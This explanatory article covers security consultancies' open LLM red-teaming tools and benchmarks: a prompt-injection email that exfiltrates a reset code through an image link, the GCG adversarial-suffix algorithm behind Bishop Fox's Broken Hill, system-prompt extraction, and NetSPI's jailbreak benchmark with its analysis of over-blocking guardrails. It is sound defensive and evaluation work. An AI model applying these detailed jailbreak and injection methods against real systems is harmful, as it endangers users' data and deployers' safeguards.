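# Security consultancies as producers of open AI red-teaming tools and benchmarks

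## How penetration-testing firms came to test language models

A security consultancy, or penetration-testing firm, is a company that clients pay to attack their computer systems and explain how the attack worked. Since 2024, several of these firms have published free tools and benchmarks for attacking large language models (LLMs), which are AI models that produce text from a text prompt. Some of the tools also attack the products that companies build on these models. Testers call this red teaming because they play the attacker. Penetration testers came to AI from security red teaming, which looks for ways to break into or misuse a system. *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, from the consultancy NVISO, distinguishes this from content red teaming, which tries to make a model write something harmful or biased.

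### What a client buys

Penetration-testing firms sell engagements, each a paid test for one client over an agreed period. An engagement begins with permission, since much of what a tester does would otherwise be a crime, and with a scope, which sets out what the tester may touch. An AI product adds new items to the scope. The *LLM Pentesting Checklist* from the consultancy 7ASecurity begins with the exact model version, because a model that the client rents from another company can behave differently after an update. It then covers the data sources and tools that the model can reach. The client also decides how much to reveal. The consultants see only what an outsider would see in a black-box test, get the source code and design documents in a white-box test, and get something in between in a grey-box test.

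The client receives a report at the end of the test. 7ASecurity promises engineers a working demonstration of anything exploitable, with steps to reproduce it, and managers can get a short summary of the exposure. *AI security testing*, guidance from the community project OWASP AI Exchange, lists a retest after repairs as the last of its eight steps. The contract usually keeps the findings confidential, so a firm can find the same flaw at many clients without being able to name any of those clients.

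The risk-advisory company Kroll, which has its own team of attackers, completed more than 100 assessments with generative-AI components in 2025. Its *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls this work a natural evolution of its web and cloud testing, and the examples, all from unnamed clients, fit that description. One retailer let customers claim a refund by uploading a picture of the receipt, which an AI system checked against the purchase records. Kroll's testers laid text over the image, and the system approved the refund at once instead of sending it to a human. The fault would be familiar to a web tester, because the application trusted input that a user controlled.

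NVISO built a demonstration chatbot with an equally old fault. Only the administrator was supposed to fetch company documents, but no code enforced this. The application described each user's permissions to the model and relied on it to refuse any other request, so anyone who could get the model to ignore those permissions gained the administrator's powers.

Older testing had not prepared testers for the randomness of language models. The same input can fail several times and then work, so the OWASP AI Exchange recommends running each attack repeatedly and reporting its success rate instead of a single pass or fail.

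### One hostile email

After a year of testing clients' LLM applications, Capitella, writing for the consultancy WithSecure (now Reversec), gave an example in *Spikee* that illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. An LLM application is a product that wraps a model in code, data and tools. Capitella's was a mock webmail service with a button that summarizes the inbox. When the user presses it, the code joins the emails into one block of text, puts a request for a summary in front, sends everything to the model and displays the answer.

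Suppose the inbox holds a password-reset message, and an attacker sends an email to the same address. After some ordinary text, the attacker's email instructs the model to add an image link to the summary, with the reset code in the link's web address. The model receives the application's request and the attacker's instruction as sentences in a single run of text. If it follows the attacker's instruction, the user's browser sends the code to the attacker's server when it tries to load the image, even though the user has only pressed a button.

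This is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text that an application passed to it as data. The injection is indirect when the text sits in a document, an email or a web page, and direct when the attacker types it into the application's input box. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. Capitella separates the two by their targets. A generic jailbreak gets a model into a conversation it should have declined, while an injection uses the model to attack the application's users. The output of an injection, such as an image link in a summary, may not be forbidden content in itself.

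In practice, prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap. Capitella's test emails wrapped the injected instruction in phrasings taken from known jailbreaks. The *LLM Jailbreak* entry in MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques includes cases where the attacker jailbreaks a model to operate its tools.

Many applications add a guardrail, a filter outside the model that tries to block malicious inputs or unsafe outputs. An online pharmacy that Kroll tested had one in front of a chatbot that answered questions about drugs. Kroll's team got an injection past the guardrail and made the chatbot give inaccurate drug information.

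To measure how vulnerable the webmail application was, Capitella sent it 60 versions of the hostile email. A judge is the rule or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Capitella's judge searched each summary for a canary, a marker string whose presence shows that the model followed the injected instruction. The canary appeared in 19 of the 60 summaries, so the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that reach their goal under a stated test, was about 32%.

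The words "under a stated test" matter in that definition because the result can vary with the test. Thirty of the 60 emails used one kind of separator to set off the injected text, and 12 of them worked. The other 30 used a different kind, and 7 worked. With groups that small, the gap may be due to chance, but a tester who had used only one separator would have reported either 40% or 23% for the same application. An attacker needs only one success, and Capitella warns that a low ASR does not make an application secure, particularly as this test used a fixed list of emails. An adaptive attack, which changes in response to how the target behaves, would probably do better.

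An LLM judge is another source of error. A canary search works only if the tester knows in advance which string to look for. To recognise harmful prose, the current version of the same tool, Reversec's *Simple Prompt Injection Kit for Evaluation and Exploitation*, uses a second LLM as judge. In NVISO's chatbot test, the judge model's verdicts indicated that the chatbot had resisted 93.33% of attacks. A manual review found one break that the judge had missed, which lowered the figure to 86.66%. One correction changed the result that much because the test was very small; the percentages are consistent with fifteen cases.

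### Vendors, labs and academics

Several other kinds of organisation also do this work, including security product vendors, which sell software or subscriptions, whereas consultancies sell their testers' time. Cisco is a vendor that also publishes research. Its *Proprietary Problems* covers attacks on 15 models, and the company keeps a running leaderboard of other models.

A frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable models, has an internal red team that can test a product before anyone outside sees it. Microsoft's red team described its experience testing the company's own AI products in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025).

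Academic groups publish methods or measurements instead of completing engagements for clients. Some independent research organisations work in much the same way. FAR.AI, for instance, estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each of four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and published the ranking in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

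Few of the consultancies only do consulting. Praetorian sells a software platform called Guard, and Praetorian's *Augustus* presents the firm's free LLM scanner as part of that platform. SpecterOps's website lists a platform alongside penetration testing and AI red teaming, and NetSPI also has a platform. Bishop Fox announces in a banner on its *Offensive Security Blog* that it has joined OpenAI's Daybreak Defense Network. These ties matter when a firm publishes a tool or a ranking, because it may also have a product to sell or a partner to keep.

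### Free tools, old and new

Consultancies were giving tools away long before they tested language models, partly for commercial reasons. Bishop Fox's *Hacking Tools and Research*, for example, includes Sliver, software for controlling compromised machines during a simulated break-in, and CloudFox, which finds attack paths through cloud infrastructure. It also includes GitGot, which searches public code for passwords left there by mistake, and a practical guide to hacking drones. Bishop Fox listed 81 repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub.

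Bishop Fox lists its LLM attack tool, Broken Hill, in its catalogue between a program that decrypts firewall firmware and one that extracts information from JavaScript. According to *Broken Hill*, the tool implements a technique that Andy Zou and fellow researchers devised. Praetorian turned releasing tools into a campaign with *12 Caesars*, which promised twelve tools in twelve weeks, each "forged on real engagements".

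The three best-known general tools for testing LLMs originated outside security consultancies, and companies that sell AI models, or the chips and services behind them, now own all three.

- **garak** belongs to the chipmaker NVIDIA, which maintains it with outside contributors under the Apache licence. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* compares it to nmap, the standard program for scanning networks. It runs a library of probes, each a packaged attack test, against a model, by default asks for ten answers to each prompt, and reports how often the model failed.
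- **PyRIT** belongs to Microsoft, which made it public in February 2024; Microsoft (2024) offered it to security professionals and machine-learning engineers alike. It combines automated scans with attacks that adapt over several turns of conversation. Microsoft's red team credits it with a shift from fully manual probing to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*' mixture of human testing and automation.
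- **promptfoo** belongs to OpenAI. It runs tests that a developer defines in a configuration file, and can generate the attacks as well. Webster and D'Angelo, in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, put its users at more than 350,000 developers. OpenAI (2026) announced the purchase on 9 March 2026, and the project's own page, Promptfoo, confirms that it is now part of OpenAI and still carries the permissive MIT licence.

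Consultancies use general tools, as NVISO did when it tested a chatbot with promptfoo. These tools can test whole applications as well as bare models, and Microsoft's *PyRIT* can even operate a web page through an automated browser. Consultancies also write their own tools, partly to save time. Capitella found it costly and slow to fire thousands of generic attacks at one client's feature, and preferred a small set written for that feature. 44CON's *Another Prompt Bites the Dust* (2025), the programme entry for a talk on the same tool, likewise describes a method for "time-constrained assessments".

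That explanation does not cover every release. NetSPI's *Open LLM Security Benchmark* is a paper that compares models, and its companion article, *Balancing Security and Usability of Large Language Models*, is for organisations choosing one. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), Trail of Bits published the tool Anamorpher along with the weakness it exploits. Trail of Bits also made public its audit of the AI assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser. The scanner in Praetorian's *Augustus* (2026) and the test bench in SpecterOps' *Jailbreaker* (2026), which Techzine describes as open source, package attacks for repeated use.

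| Firm | Release | Date | What it attacks | Licence | What the firm published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop Fox | Broken Hill | 24 September 2024 | LLMs, with computed messages that override their training or instructions | MIT | Tool and a walkthrough of the method |
| NetSPI | Open LLM Security Benchmark | Before 2026 | LLMs, with jailbreaks; also measures usability | New BSD | Paper with an analysis of leading models |
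| WithSecure, now Reversec | Spikee | Early 2025 | LLMs, applications and guardrails, with prompt injection and jailbreaks | Open source | Tool, results from a demonstration application, and a benchmark of LLMs |
| Trail of Bits | Anamorpher | 21 August 2025 | AI systems that shrink images, with instructions that appear only after shrinking | Open source | Tool and successful attacks on named products |
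| Trail of Bits | Comet audit for Perplexity | After August 2025 | A browser's AI assistant, to extract private Gmail data | None (findings, not software) | Four injection techniques |
| Praetorian | Augustus | 6 February 2026 | LLMs from 28 providers, with more than 210 packaged attacks | Apache 2.0 | Tool |
| SpecterOps | Jailbreaker | 29 June 2026 | LLM systems, with families of jailbreak techniques | Open source | Tool |

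## Broken Hill: Bishop Fox turns an academic attack into a working tool

Ben Lincoln, a managing principal at Bishop Fox, announced Broken Hill on 24 September 2024 in the *Technical Research* section of the firm's blog. Unlike garak, which has a library of prepared probes, Broken Hill computes new text for a specific model, using an algorithm that academics had published fourteen months earlier. Bishop Fox wanted it to become the "sqlmap of LLM testing", a reference to the program that testers use to find and exploit database flaws with little manual work.

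### The greedy coordinate gradient attack

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm called greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. It adds a suffix to the end of the user's request, made up of a few tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes). GCG then changes only the suffix, one token at a time, until the model becomes likely to begin its reply by agreeing to the request. A model that begins by agreeing tends to go on to comply.

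The researchers had to choose the opening with some care. If they had aimed only for a first word such as "Sure", the search could have succeeded with a suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke. Their target opening therefore repeated the request as well as agreeing to it. The quantity that GCG minimizes, its loss, is:

loss = −log p(target opening | request + suffix)

Here p is the probability that the model writes exactly that opening, calculated as the product of each token's probability given everything before it. A loss near zero means the model is almost certain to begin as the attacker wants.

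Finding a good suffix is hard because a token cannot change by a small amount. With a suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, the size of Llama 2's, there are about 640,000 possible single-token swaps, and measuring the loss for each would take a separate run of the model. GCG gets by with far fewer:

1. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the choice of token at each position. The gradient estimates how the loss would change for every possible swap, and one backward calculation through the model provides all the estimates together.
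2. At each position it shortlists the 256 tokens with the best estimates. That leaves about 5,120 swaps, from which it draws 512 at random.
3. It runs the model on all 512 candidates, measures the actual loss of each and keeps the best one.

Zou and colleagues repeated this cycle 500 times. The measuring step is necessary because the gradient gives only a linear approximation, which can be quite inaccurate for a change as large as replacing a whole token. The algorithm is greedy because it takes the best candidate in the batch without looking ahead, even when that candidate is worse than the suffix it replaces.

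AutoPrompt, an earlier method, worked almost the same way but picked a single position in advance and considered swaps only there. In tests that required Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model, to produce an exact harmful string, GCG succeeded with 88% of the strings and AutoPrompt with 25%, using the same number of model runs per cycle. The researchers also fitted a single suffix to 25 harmful requests and tried it on 100 others, where it succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 84% on Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat.

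GCG needs the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, because the attacker has to calculate backwards through them to get the gradient. Even the loss requires the probability of an opening that the model may never produce, and a chat service normally returns only the text that the model did produce.

### What Bishop Fox built around the algorithm

Bishop Fox started from demonstration code that Zou and colleagues had published. Much of the firm's work went into making the attack run on hardware that a consultant might own. Testing 512 candidates per cycle takes a lot of graphics memory, so Broken Hill tests 48 by default. According to Broken Hill's *All command-line options*, this is typically few enough to attack a two-billion-parameter model on a device with 24 GB of memory, such as NVIDIA's RTX 4090 gaming card. Testing fewer candidates makes the attack less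 efficient, and Bishop Fox considers their number probably the most important factor in its efficiency. A tester can recover some of the lost efficiency by making the tool draw again until it finds a candidate that improves on the current suffix, or at least is not much worse.

Running the attack without a graphics card was barely practical at first. The demonstration code loaded the model's weights in a 16-bit number format that suits graphics cards but is extremely slow on some ordinary processors. Bishop Fox found the cause after the release and changed the format in version 0.34 of Broken Hill. A two-cycle test on one model that had taken more than 25 hours then took a little over three minutes.

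A run can last hours or days even on good hardware, so version 0.34 saves the run's state after every cycle, including that of every random number generator. If a tester stops a run at 200 cycles and later extends it to 400, the result should be identical to that of an uninterrupted run.

A suffix can also work on the tester's copy of a model and fail on the client's, because deployed models usually choose their words with some randomness. Broken Hill can try each suffix on several instances of the model with different random seeds. Bishop Fox reasons that a suffix is unlikely to work on someone else's system if it works in only one of four such trials. With an option called rollback, the tool can return to an earlier, more successful suffix when the number of successes falls from one cycle to the next. This compensates for the greedy step, which can accept a worse suffix. Bishop Fox illustrates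 rollback with an attack on Phi-3, one of Microsoft's small open models.

Supporting many model families took a surprising amount of work because each message to a chat model sits between markers that show who is speaking, and these markers differ from family to family. An attack computed with the wrong markers will probably fail outside the tool. Bishop Fox relied on an existing library for these conversation templates. When the library does not recognise a model, it can fall back on a template that opens with a long discussion of a ten-year-old's birthday party. Bishop Fox also found that several templates were missing or slightly wrong, so it wrote its own.

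Some options only make sense for people who write reports for clients. GCG will use any token that lowers the loss, including slurs, so Bishop Fox lets testers exclude offensive words. Clients are likely to take a report better without them, and some target systems ignore messages that contain them. Another option excludes the names of languages. If the word "Deutsch" gets into a suffix, the model may refuse the request in German, and the tool's rule-based judge then records the refusal as a successful jailbreak.

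### Refusals and secrets

Bishop Fox tried the attack on two kinds of restriction. A model's developer trains it to refuse harmful requests. The company that builds an application on the model may also use the system prompt (the standing instructions that the application sends before the conversation) to tell the model to keep certain information from users.

In Broken Hill's *Model notes*, Bishop Fox recorded success against trained refusals for two model families, Phi-2 and Phi-3, and against secrecy instructions for seven: Gemma, Gemma 2, Phi-2, Phi-3, Qwen, Qwen 2 and TinyLlama. The notes are weak evidence that secrecy is easier to break, though one could guess as much, since secrecy rests on a few sentences in a prompt instead of on training. The refusal entries for the other five families are marked "TBD", as are most entries for the remaining models, so the shorter list may only reflect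 what the firm had tested. Bishop Fox gave no success rates, and a "yes" may mean that the attack worked once. For Phi-3, it also tried the tool's output on five versions of the model in Ollama, a program for running models locally. Some of those versions store the weights in heavily compressed form.

Secrecy matters more to a penetration tester because the system prompt belongs to the client. A chatbot that can be made to write a death threat may embarrass the client, but the underlying weakness is in a model that somebody else trained. The client's own instructions may contain a password or, as in NVISO's demonstration chatbot, the rules for who can see what. If a tester can extract or override them, the client can repair the fault by taking the secret out of the prompt and enforcing the rules in code.

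GCG needs little adjustment to extract hidden instructions. The tester asks for the instructions and sets as the target a reply that begins by announcing them, so the tester does not need to know them beforehand.

Bishop Fox demonstrated the attack on a practice lab that Derek Rush, one of Lincoln's colleagues, had published two weeks before Broken Hill. In the lab, an LLM plays a music shop employee guarding a secret. A customer's message can contain at most 512 characters, all from a permitted set. A second LLM checks that the message is not a jailbreak and is something a customer might ask, and Bishop Fox also required the answer to be suitable for a customer. Lincoln used Broken Hill to make Phi-3 disclose the secret and to get past the gatekeeper models, and the tool's filters kept the text within the permitted characters. The lab is closer to a client's application than a bare model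 would be, but it still favours the attacker, because the firm knew which models it faced and could run its own copies.

### Attacking models without their weights

Bishop Fox says Broken Hill generates messages for "another instance of the same LLM", which suits an engagement where the client runs an open model. Many clients rent a closed model instead. The tester then has to compute a suffix on an open model and hope that it transfers to the closed one, which Bishop Fox does not promise.

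Zou and colleagues had some success with this in 2023. They fitted suffixes to several open models at once, then tried them on closed models with 388 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of requests each closed model complied with.

| Closed model | No attack | One suffix | At least one of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
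| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

Transfer depends heavily on the target, as the result for Claude 2 shows. Zou and colleagues suggested that transfer to the GPT models was easier because Vicuna, one of their open stand-ins, had learned from ChatGPT's output. A tester would then want a stand-in that resembles the target, and may not have one. Extra computing time does not solve the problem, since transfer improved during the first half of a run and then declined, apparently because the suffix was becoming too specific to the open models. Zou and colleagues gave OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic their preliminary results before publication, so the developers of all five models had early warning. The percentages do not show how current models would fare.

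*Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024) describes a way to attack a model without a stand-in. It builds on the two steps of each GCG cycle, in which a gradient filters the candidates and a measurement then selects the best one. An attacker who can query the target may be able to select candidates without the gradient, but this requires sending the target a large number of messages, which a client's monitoring might notice.

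Another practical weakness of GCG suffixes is that they usually look like gibberish. Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* that such attacks have had limited practical impact, partly because existing defences easily detect incoherent text. A defence can measure a message's perplexity, which is how surprising a language model finds the text, and reject anything far outside the normal range. Broken Hill can restrict a suffix to printable characters, but ordinary words in a senseless order would still stand out. The music-shop demonstration did not test this kind of defence, since its gatekeepers judged what a message meant and did not measure its perplexity.

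A skilled human may also be quicker. When the suffixes failed on GPT-3.5, one of Zou's co-authors kept the suffix but spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request by hand, and GPT-3.5 then complied with nearly all of them.

### Other implementations and the tool's upkeep

The AI security company Gray Swan, whose founding team included co-inventors of GCG, had already tried to make the algorithm easier to use. On 25 July 2024, two months before Broken Hill's release, it published a Python package called nanoGCG. Gray Swan's *nanoGCG* (2024) describes the package as fast, lightweight and straightforward for others to build on. A researcher can call nanoGCG from an experiment, whereas Broken Hill is a complete program with saved sessions, filters and logs for someone running a test.

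Broken Hill normally samples candidates the way the original demonstration did, but it can use the newer nanoGCG's sampling method instead, and must do so to change several tokens in one cycle. The demonstration code also shifted the loss calculation by one position without explaining why, which puzzled Bishop Fox until a comment in nanoGCG cleared it up. A language model's output at each position predicts the next token, so the calculation has to read each prediction one position before the token it refers to. Broken Hill includes an option to leave out the shift, but Bishop Fox warns that using it breaks the attack.

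Small errors like that can make a model look safer than it is, because a broken attack and a robust model both produce a low success rate. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) found that implementations of LLM attacks are fragmented and often buggy, which makes it hard to reproduce results or compare studies. In response, it provides a common toolbox of twelve attacks and seven datasets that tracks compute use and gives repeatable results. Broken Hill has had similar problems. A bug in one early version stopped its rollback feature from working. Before the first public release, Bishop Fox also removed most of its collected results from Broken Hill's documentation, because they came from very early versions with incompatible syntax and might have caused confusion about reproducibility.

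Bishop Fox no longer seems to maintain the tool actively. As of April 2026, the latest update to its public repository was on 18 December 2024, less than three months after the release, although Bishop Fox still listed Broken Hill among its tools in May 2026. A lack of updates is a particular problem for this kind of software because changes to the libraries it uses often break it, and a new model family may need a new template or code changes. Broken Hill therefore requires specific versions of those libraries, and it supports only Python 3.11. Testers can still use the algorithm through other packages, including Praetorian's Augustus.

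## NetSPI's Open LLM Security Benchmark: resistance to jailbreaks against usefulness

In December 2024 NetSPI published a benchmark to help clients decide which model to rent from a cloud provider and whether to switch on the provider's guardrails. A tool like Broken Hill cannot reach the weights of a model rented this way. The benchmark compares 23 models by how easily an attacker can jailbreak them, and for some of them it also measures how well they answer ordinary questions. NetSPI wanted to show how much usefulness organisations give up when they make a model more secure, so that each could choose according to its needs and appetite for risk. All 23 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the trade-off that NetSPI inferred from them is still an open question.

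### How the test worked

NetSPI tested models from Amazon, Anthropic, AI21 Labs, Cohere, Meta and Mistral AI on Amazon's Bedrock, and OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure. It did not have the models' weights, so it could not compute attacks from gradients and used language models to write them instead. One model, the generator, writes an attack prompt and sends it to the target. A second model, the evaluator, checks the target's answer to see whether the attack worked. If it failed, the generator gets feedback and writes a new prompt. Nothing carries over from one series of attempts to the next.

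Each series started from one of 25 known jailbreak techniques. Fourteen use what NetSPI calls contextual redirection, which moves the harmful request into another setting, such as a programming exercise or a trivia question. Others give the target a persona, tell it to disregard its instructions or ask for the answer as a poem. One adds an adversarial suffix, the kind that Broken Hill generates. The generator had up to five attempts per technique in the first round and up to 20 in the second, which covered seven of the models.

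NetSPI tested those seven models with and without the cloud providers' guardrails. On Bedrock, it used Amazon's content filter and a detector for prompt attacks. On Azure, it used Microsoft's content filter and Prompt Shield, a separate model that detects jailbreaks, but left the detector for indirect injection off. The benchmark therefore covers direct attacks by users, but not attacks hidden in emails or documents.

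### What the three scores mean

The main score, breakability, is the number of successful jailbreaks divided by the number of failed ones, multiplied by 100. Cohere's Command R+ had the worst score, 20.08. That is not a 20% success rate, because the formula divides by failures and not by all attempts. With 20.08 successes for every 100 failures, the plain success rate is:

20.08 / (100 + 20.08) = 16.7%

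So about one attempt in six worked. For models that rarely break, the two numbers are practically the same.

NetSPI defines the score inconsistently. It says the score runs from 0 to 100, but a ratio of successes to failures has no upper limit, so a model that broke three times out of four would score 300. An appendix instead describes a simple percentage of prompts, which would make Command R+'s success rate 20.08%. The only published count doesn't show which formula NetSPI used, because both give the same rounded score when successes are so rare. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke twice in the first round and scored 0.33, which implies about 600 attempts.

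It is also unclear whether an "attempt" is a single message or a whole series. The results fit single messages better. A series of up to 20 messages has more chances to succeed than a series of up to five, so if an attempt were a series, the share of successful attempts should have risen clearly in the second round. But without guardrails, three of the seven models scored lower, and the other four rose by less than one point.

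If each message from a persistent attacker to Command R+ had an independent 16.7% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be 60% after five messages and 97% after 20. These figures are only a rough guide because real attempts are not independent. The generator adapts, and some techniques may never work on a given model.

Researchers have drawn wrong conclusions by overlooking this effect. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study whose new jailbreak method appeared to beat GCG, the algorithm behind Broken Hill, by 89% to 31%. The new method was allowed 392 responses per request, while GCG was allowed one. Even a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. NetSPI avoided this mistake by giving every model in a round the same limit, and it told readers not to compare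 scores between the two rounds.

The second measure is the mean number of attempts per successful jailbreak, which NetSPI treats as a rough guide to an attacker's time and expense. It can mislead because it excludes every series of attempts that failed. In the first round, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the hardest of the 23 models to break but had the lowest mean, 1.5 attempts, because the only two successful jailbreaks against it came early. When NetSPI allowed 20 attempts, Claude's mean rose to 12.41, the highest of the seven models.

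Usability, the third measure, is the share of correct answers to nearly 80,000 questions from 12 public question sets, which Meta had used to evaluate one of its Llama models. The sets include trivia, general-knowledge exams and reading comprehension. Software can mark a multiple-choice answer by matching text, but a free-form answer can be correct in many wordings. For free-form answers, NetSPI calculated eight measures of similarity between the model's answer and each accepted answer. A boosted decision tree, which combines the outputs of many small sets of yes-or-no rules, then classified the answer as correct or incorrect. NetSPI labelled the tree's training examples partly by hand and partly with GPT-3.5. The firm acknowledges that it had limited training data and that ideally no language model would have done any of the labelling.

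The "usability" score is a mark on a trivia exam, so it is a weak indicator of whether, for example, a customer-service chatbot helps customers. It also separated the models poorly, since five of the six that have a score fell between 0.52 and 0.60. It is better suited to detecting a guardrail that blocks harmless questions, because every blocked question counts as a wrong answer.

### The scores

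Scores in the first round ranged from 0.33 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 20.08 for Command R+, with GPT-4o at 8.17. Five models scored below 1, three from Anthropic and two from Meta's Llama 2 family. The order of those five means very little, because two successes in about 600 attempts are compatible with a true rate from roughly 0.04% to 1.2%, a range that covers all five scores.

Mistakes by the evaluator could matter just as much. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the success rate that a test will show on average:

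measured rate = (share of real successes detected × true rate) + (false alarm rate × (1 − true rate))

If the evaluator wrongly counted one safe answer in a hundred as a jailbreak, a model that was never jailbroken would score about 1, worse than all five of these models. NetSPI gives no error rate for its evaluator. The errors may also differ between targets, which would distort a ranking even if the evaluator's overall accuracy were the same for each target. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's particular way of answering safely for harmful output but rarely made that mistake with other models.

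The table gives the results of the second round, with up to 20 attempts per technique.

| Model | Guardrail | Breakability without guardrail | Breakability with guardrail | Usability without guardrail | Usability with guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Bedrock | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Bedrock | 2.29 | 1.76 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Bedrock | 4.58 | 1.83 | No score | No score |
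| GPT-4o mini | Azure | 5.08 | 3.36 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | Azure | 8.47 | 6.07 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Bedrock | 10.52 | 3.62 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Mistral Large 2 | Bedrock | 13.44 | 6.20 | 0.55 | 0.28 |

NetSPI's headline finding is that guardrails cut average breakability from 6.73 to 3.57 and average usability from 0.54 to 0.37. NetSPI describes these as averages across all models, but they cover only the six models in the table that have a usability score. The 23 models in the first round have an average breakability of 6.29 without guardrails. For the seven that NetSPI tested both with and without guardrails in that round, the average falls from 6.74 to 3.24. Breakability therefore falls by about half in both the six-model and seven-model averages.

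Results for individual models are less stable. In the first round, GPT-4o's breakability rose slightly with Azure's guardrails on, from 8.17 to 8.27. In the second round, it fell from 8.47 to 6.07 with them on. The guardrails may help mainly against longer series of attempts, or one of the two results may be due to chance. NetSPI published no margins of error to help decide between these explanations.

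The guardrails worked best against crude attacks. They completely blocked two techniques in which the attacker tells the model to ignore its instructions, and they more than halved the success of seven others, including adversarial suffixes. Those nine included only one of the five most successful techniques overall. In the other four, the attacker posed as a desperate writer, a person with a visual impairment or an expert, or put the harmful goal into a poem.

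The remaining technique is called "Direct", which suggests that the generator asked for the harmful content with little or no disguise. If so, some of its successes may have been answers to requests that the model had no reason to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in another study, where models complied with 31% to 52% of 160 supposedly harmful requests in their original form. One was for an explanation of how subscriptions to adult websites work, which no reasonable reading of the providers' policies forbids. NetSPI did not publish its harmful requests with the paper, so readers cannot check for the same problem. It also combined each technique's successes across all models and reserved the detailed breakdown for clients. Cisco, by contrast, recommends publishing success rates by family of attack with every model release.

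### Is the trade-off inherent?

NetSPI concluded that security and usefulness are fundamentally at odds. Its own figures look quite different once the two clouds are separated:

| Guardrail | Change in breakability | Change in usability |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock (four models) | −55% | −49% |
| Azure (two models) | −30% | −1% |

Nearly all the lost usability came from Amazon's guardrails, though the combined average doesn't show this. Azure's guardrails stopped fewer attacks but barely reduced the number of correct answers. NetSPI tested Azure's guardrails only on OpenAI's models and Amazon's only on other developers' models, so the models could also account for the difference. But usability fell by between 46% and 50% on all four Bedrock models, which came from three developers, so the guardrails are a much more likely cause.

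The guardrail blocked a surprising number of exam questions with little or no sensitive content. NetSPI suspects overly strict tuning, though it adds that Amazon does not publish how Guardrails works and may have intended this behaviour. The format of the questions could also be the cause. Amazon's guidance tells developers to tag the user's part of the input, since the detector may otherwise flag an application's own instructions as an attack. NetSPI wrapped its multiple-choice questions in careful instructions about how to answer, and it does not mention using the tags.

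Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025) later found a similar pattern in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*. They ran several guardrails on harmless and hostile prompts and gave each an F1 score, which reaches 1 only if the guardrail makes no mistakes. Bedrock's guardrail scored 0.938 or more on three of five harmless sets, but only 0.112 on a popular public collection of prompts. Many prompts in that collection ask the model to play a role, which a detector could easily confuse with a jailbreak persona. Azure's content filter scored 0.995 on the same collection, but on one set of attacks it scored 0.010 and Bedrock's guardrail scored 0.922. Kuamr and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, which sells a competing guardrail that did well in their test, so their ranking calls for some caution.

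They argue that no guardrail can be safe, useful and convenient at once. Some of their results suggest that the drawback can be delay instead of blocked questions. When they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a guardrail and had it reason step by step, it did well on most of the hostile and harmless sets but took about eight seconds per message. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, likewise found none that was best on all its measures, which included attack success, false alarms, added delay and memory use.

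*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found no guardrail model that combined few misses with few false alarms. Meta's LlamaGuard models blocked almost no harmless prompts but let through 78% to 96% of harmful ones. The best compromise, Qwen3Guard, missed 18% of harmful prompts and blocked 9% of harmless ones.

All this shows that the guardrails of 2024 and 2025 were imperfect, which is a weaker claim than NetSPI's. A single filter with an adjustable threshold does have a trade-off, since a stricter setting catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent users. A better filter can catch more attacks while blocking fewer innocent users. Measuring the trade-off within a guardrail requires running it at several strengths, but NetSPI used only the medium setting.

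The models also show little trade-off between resistance to jailbreaks and usefulness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the hardest to break and scored 0.57 for usability, just below the top score of 0.60. Llama 3.1 8B was the second hardest to break and the least useful. Six models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results give no reason to think that a secure model has to be less useful.

NetSPI has since softened its position somewhat. In an article about a webinar from around autumn 2025, it said that some frontier models had become more secure without a noticeable drop in usability, though it named no models and gave no figures. It still holds that every model will break eventually, so companies should build their applications to limit the damage.

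More recent rankings are also evidence against an inherent trade-off between security and capability across models. F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of the security vendor F5, reported in July that Claude Sonnet 5 ranked first for resistance to common attacks. It also had the highest capability score of any model above 90 on the 100-point security index. By November, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* showed more mixed results. Claude Sonnet 5 still led on security with 98.00, but eight others in the top ten had higher performance scores than its 23.2%. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best performance score of the ten, 57.6%, and a security score of 92.00. These rankings show that a model can be both secure and capable, but a list of the ten most secure models cannot show how the two qualities relate across all models.

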